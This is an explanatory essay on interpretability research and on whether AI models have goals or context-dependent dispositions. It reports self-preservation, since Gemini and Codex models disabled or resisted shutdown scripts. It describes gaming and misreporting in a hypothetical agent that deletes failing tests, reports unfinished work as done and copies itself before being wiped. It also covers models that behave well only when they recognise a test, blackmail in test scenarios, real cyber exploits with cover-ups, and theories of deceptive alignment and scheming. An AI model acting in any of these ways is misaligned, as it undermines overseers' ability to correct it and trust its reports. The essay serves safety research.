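# Interpretability without a single learned objective: mapping what AI models tend to do in which contexts

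## The search for a learned objective and the turn to dispositions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A network consists of a very large number of numerical parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts little by little until the network's outputs score well on a measure the developers chose. The developers know the measure and can observe the outputs, but nobody wrote the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are trained this way, first to predict text and then to act as assistants.

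Safety researchers want to predict how a model will behave in untested situations. One appealing approach was to find the model's goal. If a network contained its own objective and researchers could read it, they could predict what the network would do in a new situation by working out what would serve that objective, and they could refuse to deploy a network whose objective was bad. A less ambitious approach is to map the network's tendencies one context at a time, along with the internal mechanisms behind each. A good deal of interpretability research is now closer to this second approach, mostly for practical reasons.

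### Optimizers inside networks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for learned goals. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The route planner in a car is an optimizer because it compares routes and keeps the fastest. The training algorithm is also an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings. The trained network usually isn't. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors because training selected it for that, but it doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph.

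Training could, however, produce a network that does search, for example one that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and the training algorithm the base optimizer. ("Mesa", from the Greek for below, is the counterpart of "meta".) The training algorithm selects networks according to the base objective, while the mesa-optimizer selects among its options according to the *mesa-objective*, which is represented inside the network. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it runs is a search, and not to a small agent somewhere inside it.

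Developers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the training algorithm found that gave good results in the training environment, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that rewards reaching something red would give exactly the same scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door. They call such a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned.

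Hubinger and colleagues describe how a capable mesa-optimizer with some other objective could behave during training as if it were aligned. They call this deceptive alignment and thought it among the most dangerous forms the problem could take. A shopkeeper who watches a new cashier for the first month faces a similar difficulty. The cash would balance every evening whether the cashier was honest or was waiting to steal until the owner was away, so the owner could not tell which until he left the cashier alone. Hubinger and colleagues also offer biological evolution as an existence proof of a mismatch, since selection for genetic fitness produced human brains, but humans pursue aims of their own and sometimes decide to have no children. They add that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

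Finding a mesa-objective looked like a job for interpretability because whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. An observer can still describe any system as if it were maximising something. Hubinger and colleagues call that something the system's behavioural objective, meaning the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a system's behaviour, a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective (1 for doing what it does, 0 for anything else), but that objective is useless to know. To learn whether a network has a mesa-objective, researchers have to look inside it. If they could locate the search procedure and the stored objective, they could compare that objective with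 the intended one before the network encountered a situation where the two led to different behaviour.

In its most ambitious form, this became a plan to reverse-engineer the whole model to establish for certain that it contains no deception. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda says the field has long focused on such hopes, which he considers too narrow.

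In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues assumed less than the people who later built hopes on it. They said outright that a trained network need not have a mesa-objective. They assumed that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but conceded in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. They were certain that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers. Whether anyone has since found a search and a stored objective in a trained network is an empirical question with its own literature.

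### Many tendencies in place of one goal

The maze agent may have learned several separate tendencies rather than a single objective such as "reach doors" or "reach red things". It may have a pull towards red patches that dominates when one is in view, a weaker pull towards door-shaped outlines, and a habit of keeping right in long corridors. Each of these helped during training. Even an observer with complete knowledge of the agent's internals might have no better way to describe its objective than to list these tendencies.

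Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, turns this possibility into a general account. It began as a theory of human values. The theory holds that when a reward arrives, learning strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more likely to run again in similar circumstances. A toddler who reaches for a glass and gets juice becomes a little more likely to reach the next time juice is in sight, but does not thereby acquire the goal of maximising lifetime juice. Over many such episodes the learner accumulates "shards", which are influences on decisions that certain contexts activate. Behaviour at any moment results from the active shards, which may reinforce or oppose one another. Goals in the ordinary sense can still form as shards begin to draw on planning and bargain with each other, but they form piecemeal, and there may be several.

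The persona view starts instead from how developers make language models. To predict text well, a network has to continue the writing of many sorts of people, real and fictional, so it can enact many characters. Each character is a *persona*, with a bundle of traits that tend to appear together. Later training favours one of them, the helpful assistant. Developers use the term too, and a page on Anthropic's *Alignment* team lists among its tasks trying to work out and implement the ideal "assistant" persona for Claude. On this view, a strange prompt or an unlucky bit of training can bring out another character, and a whole set of traits changes with it. Under shard theory, we would expect more local changes. Neither view rules out goals, since a persona may well have some, and what would count as evidence for a goal is a separate question.

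Both pictures lead to the same unit of description. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way when a certain kind of context occurs. In symbols it is a conditional probability,

P(B | C),

the probability of behaviour B given context C. To estimate it, researchers collect n contexts of kind C, run the model on each, and count the k cases in which B occurs; k/n is the estimate. The word "stable" matters, because a figure that changes whenever somebody rewords the prompt is not yet a fact about contexts of kind C. A map of dispositions is then a table. Every row has a context, a behaviour, a probability, and the internal mechanism that produces the behaviour. With the last column empty, the table is a list of test results, and it holds for contexts like the ones in the tests. A known mechanism gives some reason to expect the behaviour elsewhere, and something to take hold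 of when one wants to change it.

This notation also shows why finding a mesa-objective would have been useful. If a network had one and searched competently for ways to satisfy it, anyone who knew the objective and how the network represented its situation could compute most rows of the table without running a test. Without a single objective, researchers have to find the rows one at a time, and they never know how many remain.

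### The tools for filling in the mechanism

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them, called an *activation*. The raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. An older and much simpler approach treats the activation as a point h in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and the product h·v measures how far h extends along v. To find a direction for flattery, researchers can run the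 model on flattering and plain replies, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. If flattery grows stronger or weaker along the resulting direction, it is a *trait direction*. Whole personas may have directions too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project led by Christina Lu that began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is. After a month or two, the researchers noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which their data varied most, seemed to be an "assistant vector".

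A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property off the model's activations. The usual kind computes p = σ(w·h + b) from the activations h, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. A probe for dishonesty, for example, needs activations from answers that someone has labelled honest or dishonest. Once trained, it takes very little compute to run. Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes, a boring technique that works. A good probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it, and the probe may have learned some other difference between the two labelled groups, such as length or topic.

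*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the direction being tested. A positive α adds more of whatever the direction represents, and a negative α removes some of it. If the behaviour changes, the direction has a causal effect on it, which a probe alone cannot show. The label on the direction may still be wrong. A vector extracted for flattery could also carry a good deal of general friendliness, and the friendliness might be what changes the behaviour.

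Probes and steering vectors require a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to remove that requirement. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation h as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long learned list of directions. In the standard form, it computes coefficients f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and then a reconstruction ĥ = W₂f + b₂, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The learned list is called a *feature dictionary*, and each entry is a feature. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. The part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, h − ĥ, is part of the *unexplained remainder*.

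Researchers built these dictionaries because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts before studying them. Cammarata, who helped find the evidence for that view, now thinks he and others misread it. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main function and only 2–4% remain obscure, though he warns that the figures depend on what counts as one function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested plain neurons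 on safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At the end of 2026, it remains unclear how much of the dictionary-building was necessary.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The connections matter because two components can look alike and do different things. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both fired on the word "green" and had similar top examples. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The Second feature fed into later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and when they asked for the hex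 value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. To test whether downstream connections help in general, they gave a language model ten groups of look-alike features and had it guess which feature in each group would steer the behaviour. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance, so the usual way of labelling features is evidently a poor guide to what they cause. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and using all the information together improved it to 0.355.

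One experiment provides an example of a completed row in the map. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 factual questions with two answer options each. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to the attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on how well a "query" at the current position matches the "key" at the earlier one. Features for detected harm in the keys and a refusal feature in the query together reduced attention to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

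| Context C | Behaviour B | P(B given C) | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option factual question | Wrong answer | 0% | Attention heads pick out the correct option |
| The same, after a statement of harmful intent | Wrong answer | 51.9% | Harm features and one refusal feature lower attention on the correct option |

This row is still ambiguous, because 48.1% is about what random guessing would give with two options. The average alone cannot show whether the model loses track of the answer on every question or reliably withholds it on half of them. The two cases would need different rows, because the second would mean that some statements of intent trigger the behaviour and others don't. The researchers also ask readers to treat the work as something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper.

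The two teams' announcements depend on a distinction between average-case and worst-case claims. An average-case claim is about how often a model misbehaves over the contexts it usually meets, measured as the mean of P(B | C) when C comes from a stated distribution. A worst-case claim is that P(B | C) stays negligible for every context the model could meet, including rare and adversarial ones. A model that sabotages code whenever it meets a certain phrase, where the phrase turns up once in ten million conversations, has a very low average rate of sabotage but fails the worst-case claim. Full reverse-engineering aimed at the worst case, and the *Reverse engineering* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, still classifies it that way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed a milder hope, writing that better interpretability could greatly help people set bounds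 on a model's possible errors. A table with finitely many rows gives no such bound by itself, and people dispute how much that matters.

### Two teams change their stated aims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's behaviour through its weights and activations. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team recommends what it calls a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose an intermediate goal towards the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, find a "proxy task" on which they can measure progress with today's models, and try the simplest methods first, including just reading what the model writes.

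Tractability was a large part of the argument. Google DeepMind found the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering disappointing, including its own, and near-complete understanding still looked far off. It names several obstacles. Concepts overlap across layers. Models now produce long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so the algorithm to be understood no longer fits into one pass through the network. Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others compensate, which makes any causal conclusion less clear.

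The team had also learned to distrust its own measures of success. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features, and in hindsight it learned little from the first six months. Nobody could say what a somewhat lower error was good for. The team learned more from real tasks. It had predicted that probes built on sparse features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did help find things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had planted in a model. When the concept was already known, they did worse than what Nanda calls "dumb things", like steering vectors and linear probes.

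Changes in the models also gave the Google DeepMind team better things to study. Its leading example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, is called *evaluation awareness*. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind concludes that useful work needs neither deep understanding nor elaborate methods. It acknowledges that the subtracted vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, and so have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover, though it doubts that this happened here.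 However, subtracting several other vectors stopped all of the model's remarks about being tested without making it resort to blackmail in a test scenario, so the choice of vector matters.

In another of its cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that it would shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers did not examine the model's internals. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, so this change to C took P(B | C), in the notation above, to zero in their trials. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted in a follow-up by the research group Palisade, so the row for Gemini does not transfer to other models.

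Time pressure also played a part. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five. It regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. A reader of the announcement objected that important discoveries tend to come from curiosity with no task in view, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have planned for the uses of their theories. The team grants that this might be right and says its members disagree over how much undirected work to do. Many people still pursue the older programme of reverse-engineering, which Shallow Review estimates has 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

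Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the team's old agenda as an effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the preceding year, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

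Lindsey's reasons are practical, like Google DeepMind's, but they come from a later and more worrying period. One is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the written reasoning, the simplest of the methods that worked so well on Gemini's shutdown problem, therefore becomes less dependable as models improve, and tools that read the activations directly become more urgent. There is some evidence that these tools catch things the text omits. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

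Incidents are the other main reason. Claude and other AI models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone then has to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which contextual factors drove its decisions. Identifying those factors after the harm has occurred means filling in one entry in a map of what the model tends to do in which contexts.

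None of these reasons is a finding that networks lack mesa-objectives. Google DeepMind does not claim this, and the developments Lindsey cites are needs of present-day safety work. Google DeepMind still includes identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems among its example aims, with a matching practice task in which researchers try to extract a goal that a model has been trained to have, without knowing what it is. It comes closest to the picture of many tendencies in a footnote, where it suggests that networks have some legible structure behind the main factors in their behaviour and then a long tail of messy heuristics, but adds that its change of course does not depend on this. The original worry also persists among those who raised it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well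 aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

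## Deciding whether to look for a goal or for dispositions

Suppose that over a few hundred test runs, a coding agent deletes tests that its code fails, reports unfinished work as finished, and copies its files to a second server shortly before an administrator wipes the first. A map of dispositions would list these behaviours separately. A researcher might instead propose that the agent has one goal, getting its task marked complete, that explains all three.

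The claim that the agent has a goal of getting its task marked complete goes beyond what the three rows contain. It implies that the network has a single representation of the task being marked complete, and that this representation causes all three behaviours, so weakening it would weaken them together. The network must also use the representation to evaluate options, favouring the action that seems most likely to get the task marked complete. The goal should predict behaviour in new situations too. If a person marks the work instead of a program, the agent should start trying to win that person over, even though it has never done so before. A mesa-objective also requires an internal search, and whether anyone has found such planning inside a network is a separate question.

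A model can meet some of these conditions without the others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, from the activations of two open models, which of two tasks the model will choose. The probe's weights give a direction called the preference vector. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, adding this vector at the words that described a task had a large effect on which task the model completed. The vector also tracked the change in preferences when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, and a probe trained on the ordinary assistant steered the choices of other personas too. So Gemma seems to have a common scale of favourability that influences many of its choices. But what scores high on the scale depends partly on the character the model is playing, so finding the scale isn't enough to predict what the model would favour under an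 unfamiliar prompt.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Any fixed policy maximises some function. Let π(s) be the action a system takes in situation s, and define a reward

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The system then earns the highest possible reward at every step, whatever it does. The bottle cap's behavioural objective is a special case of this. R has an entry for every situation, so writing it down requires already knowing what the system does in all of them. Saying that the coding agent maximises something is therefore uninformative. The claim gains content only when a researcher commits to a short description of the objective before a new test and the description correctly predicts the result.

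Even when a short description fits a model's behavior, other descriptions can fit it too. A maze with blue doors can separate "reach doors" from "reach red things", but it doesn't rule out a third objective that would produce the same actions as one of them in every maze so far. More varied tests rule out more of these alternatives, but they can't distinguish a single objective from a set of habits that produces the same actions in every test.

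### Tendencies that tests do not show

Dispositions are also hard to establish from behaviour, and philosophers worked out why long before language models existed. According to the traditional account, called the conditional analysis, an object is disposed to do B in circumstances C if and only if it would do B if C occurred. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck. On this account, a tester only has to bring about C and watch whether the object does B.

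The analysis has counterexamples. One is masking, a term from the philosopher Mark Johnston. A glass packed in padding wouldn't break if someone dropped the box, but it is still fragile, because the padding prevents the breaking without changing the glass. C. B. Martin described another case in 1994, in which a live wire is connected to a device that detects any conductor about to touch the wire and immediately cuts the current. The wire is live now, but if a conductor touched it, no current would flow. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish, meaning that the circumstances that should reveal it remove it.

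A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may have a masked disposition to misbehave. The tester wanted P(B | C) but measured P(B | C, T), where T is everything in the situation that suggests a test. When Anthropic subtracted the evaluation-awareness vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5, some misbehaviour returned. The natural reading is that the subtraction removed the mask.

A disposition can be finkish only if something changes between the trigger and the response. A model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary test, but other parts of an agent can change. For example, an agent might be disposed to use any password it finds, but run inside software that adds the company's security policy to its context whenever a password appears, so that it never uses one. The software masks the disposition if it belongs to the model, but the disposition is finkish if it belongs to the whole agent,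 including its context. This distinction matters little until someone runs the same model without that software.

Tests can also mislead in the other direction, by producing behaviour that doesn't reflect a standing tendency. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to continue reasoning that had been written for it and that broke off just before naming a secret goal. Because the text already implied a secret goal, the model filled in the likeliest one, which was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded that goal, which is a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

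In David Lewis's 1997 repair, an object has the disposition, roughly, if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with C to cause B if C occurred and the object kept the property for long enough. In a language model, the property would be the mechanism in the last column of the map. This handles finks, but the padded glass still fails Lewis's condition because it keeps its structure and survives the fall. The condition also has to say that nothing interferes, and nobody has a list of what could interfere with a behaviour in a large model. So a researcher who gives up on goals still has to look inside the network, and would need a much stronger kind of guarantee to rule out hidden dispositions altogether.

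### The dispute over goal realism

Some researchers deny that a network has a goal beyond its dispositions. The best-known statement of this view is a reply to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had asked how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue some other aim later. One of his arguments is that many different goals would lead a model to scheme and so earn high reward, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn it. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

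Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. (Pope is one of the two originators of shard theory.) They take a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Only a tiny fraction of the functions that get those examples right also get most other sums right, so by counting we should expect the network to fail on new sums. But trained networks do generalise. They say the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when training strongly favours some over others.

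A defender of counting could reply that goals are different because explanations of behaviour start from them. Perhaps a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, and it might then make sense to count the possible contents. Belrose and Pope call this view *goal realism*. They instead hold *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns a collection of heuristics activated by different contexts, and that "goal" is a word people use to sort the resulting patterns of behaviour. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", aimed at readers who still accept some form of counting.

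Belrose and Pope reject the slot partly because a separable engine would be inefficient, since the network would have to keep information that matters only for goals it doesn't have. They also cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, given that the two nearly always coincide in its pond. Fodor thought the question had to have a correct answer, and concluded that the theory of natural selection had a problem because selection couldn't favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope think the question has no correct answer, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

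Their most useful example for interpretability is a hospital planning system. A language model proposes N plans for operations, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This is a search over options with a stored objective. They argue that with a very large N, the system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. A researcher who found the classifier and labelled it "avoid lawsuits" would make bad predictions about the system's behaviour.

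The example gives more reason to doubt the label than to stop looking for an objective. Someone who studied what the classifier actually scores highly and which plans the language model tends to propose could have predicted the endless cleaning. The example also shows that finding an objective inside a network is only part of the work.

Critics also tried to repair the counting argument. Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are closely linked, because a simple specification leaves many details free and so many different networks satisfy it. If possibilities are weighted this way, networks should generalise, as they do. But a capable schemer with almost any goal would also give the right answers in training, so good generalisation on sums is little evidence about goals. Another commenter wondered why such reasoning doesn't prove that deep learning never works, and pointed to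 an agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

Byrnes's reply is stronger for future systems that understand their own training, while the coin result is better evidence about simple agents. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is far too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't show that it is so unlikely, and they only sketch their reasons for thinking that training disfavours it.

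The two views predict different experimental results. If the model has a slot that holds its goal, changing the slot's contents should make the model pursue the new goal just as competently in every context. If the model has only heuristics, the same edit should work in some contexts and fail in others.

### Goals that belong to a character

Marks and colleagues offer a way to keep talk of goals without a goal slot. Their *persona selection model* is a version of the persona view on which the Assistant, the character that later training favours, can have goals in the way that a character in a novel has them. That training works roughly like evidence. Each training example, an input x with an output y, raises the weight of characters who would answer x with y:

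P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona).

This explains some odd results. When researchers trained models to insert security holes into code that users had requested, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the model toward malicious characters. When the prompts asked for insecure code, the same answers no longer indicated malice, and the broader change did not appear. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states.

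Much of this is explanation after the fact. If the insecure code had only made models sloppy, a supporter could have explained that too, by pointing out that most people who write insecure code mean well. The bird names result is harder to dismiss, because it is difficult to see how a persona-based explanation would have predicted the opposite. There is also evidence from inside the networks that directions for character traits exist before the later training begins.

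Marks and colleagues leave open whether any agency lies outside the persona. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring the preferred states about. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at one extreme. It holds that the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system, and all agency belongs to the characters it runs. An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple learned mechanism that chooses which character to run. If a router were rewarded for keeping users engaged, it could switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted to. There might also be a second character who plays the Assistant, as an actor would, or an implied author who steers the story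 toward an unpleasant outcome.

A router could deceive people even when the character it selects isn't lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice lying, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A researcher who looked for signs of lying in the active character would detect the deception only in the first case.

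An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than its own lines. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model liked (a probability problem) and one it disliked (planning to poison a city's water). The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held over many variants, but the network before post-training gave each result about half the probability. A pure predictor of text should not favor the result that leads to the Assistant's preferred task. On the shoggoth view, this could be the network's own preference, while on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits could be affecting everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much, and say they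 are unsure which view is right.

### Failures without a consistent direction

If a model pursues a wrong goal, we might expect its failures to point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure whether they do. They ran the same model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

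Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Incoherence, which the current version of the paper calls error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose two models control a thermostat that should be set to 20 degrees. Model A sets it to 22 every time, so its bias is 2, its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. Model B sets it to 18 half the time and 22 the other half. Its average is 20, so its bias is 0, but every setting is 2 degrees from the average, so its variance is 4. Both models have an error of 4, but A's incoherence is 0 and B's is 1.

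Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), programming tasks that involve repairing real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-relevant attitudes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. On every task, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions need more reasoning, they also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although accuracy hardly differed.

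The effect of model size on incoherence, by contrast, varied with difficulty. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, an optimizer minimizing a quadratic function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

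Hägele and colleagues predict from this that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most experiments, and that the incoherence ratio ignores the size of the error. A model that almost never errs can have an incoherence near 1, while a rock has an incoherence of 0. Someone replying for the research team agreed that parts of the write-up overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they measured.

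The finding about reasoning length may have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) points out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, answers reached through longer reasoning would vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them.

Even if every result holds, we can't infer a model's goal from the ratio. Model A may want a warm room, or it may have misremembered the right temperature. Model B may be careless, or it may want the people in the room to be uncomfortable. If it wants discomfort, 18 and 22 serve that goal equally well, and the measure would score its consistent pursuit of the goal as pure incoherence. The measure also requires a correct answer for comparison. The open-ended safety questions, where a hidden goal might matter most,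 had no correct answer, so Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the answers varied. Repeated runs of the same test also wouldn't detect a model that behaved well when tested and badly elsewhere.

The study is more informative about dispositions. A failure with high variance appears as a row whose probability is well between 0 and 1, and averaging over several attempts can help with it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over E attempts, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias didn't change. Averaging can't help after an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting files.

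### Preferences that grow more orderly with scale

The best evidence on the other side comes from choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They put each pair in both orders and then tried to fit a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

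P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's choices were unrelated to one another, no set of utilities would fit them well.

The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, the average utility of its possible results weighted by probability. In two-step scenarios, they tended to value a state according to the outcomes it was likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

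Some preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their values had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models resist such changes.

A single ranking that covers hundreds of outcomes and partly predicts answers to open questions is much more than a list of unrelated habits. The evidence that this ranking causes the models' choices is weaker, because it comes from probes that predicted the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. The preference vector in Gemma is better evidence that something like this ranking causes choices, at least choices between tasks.

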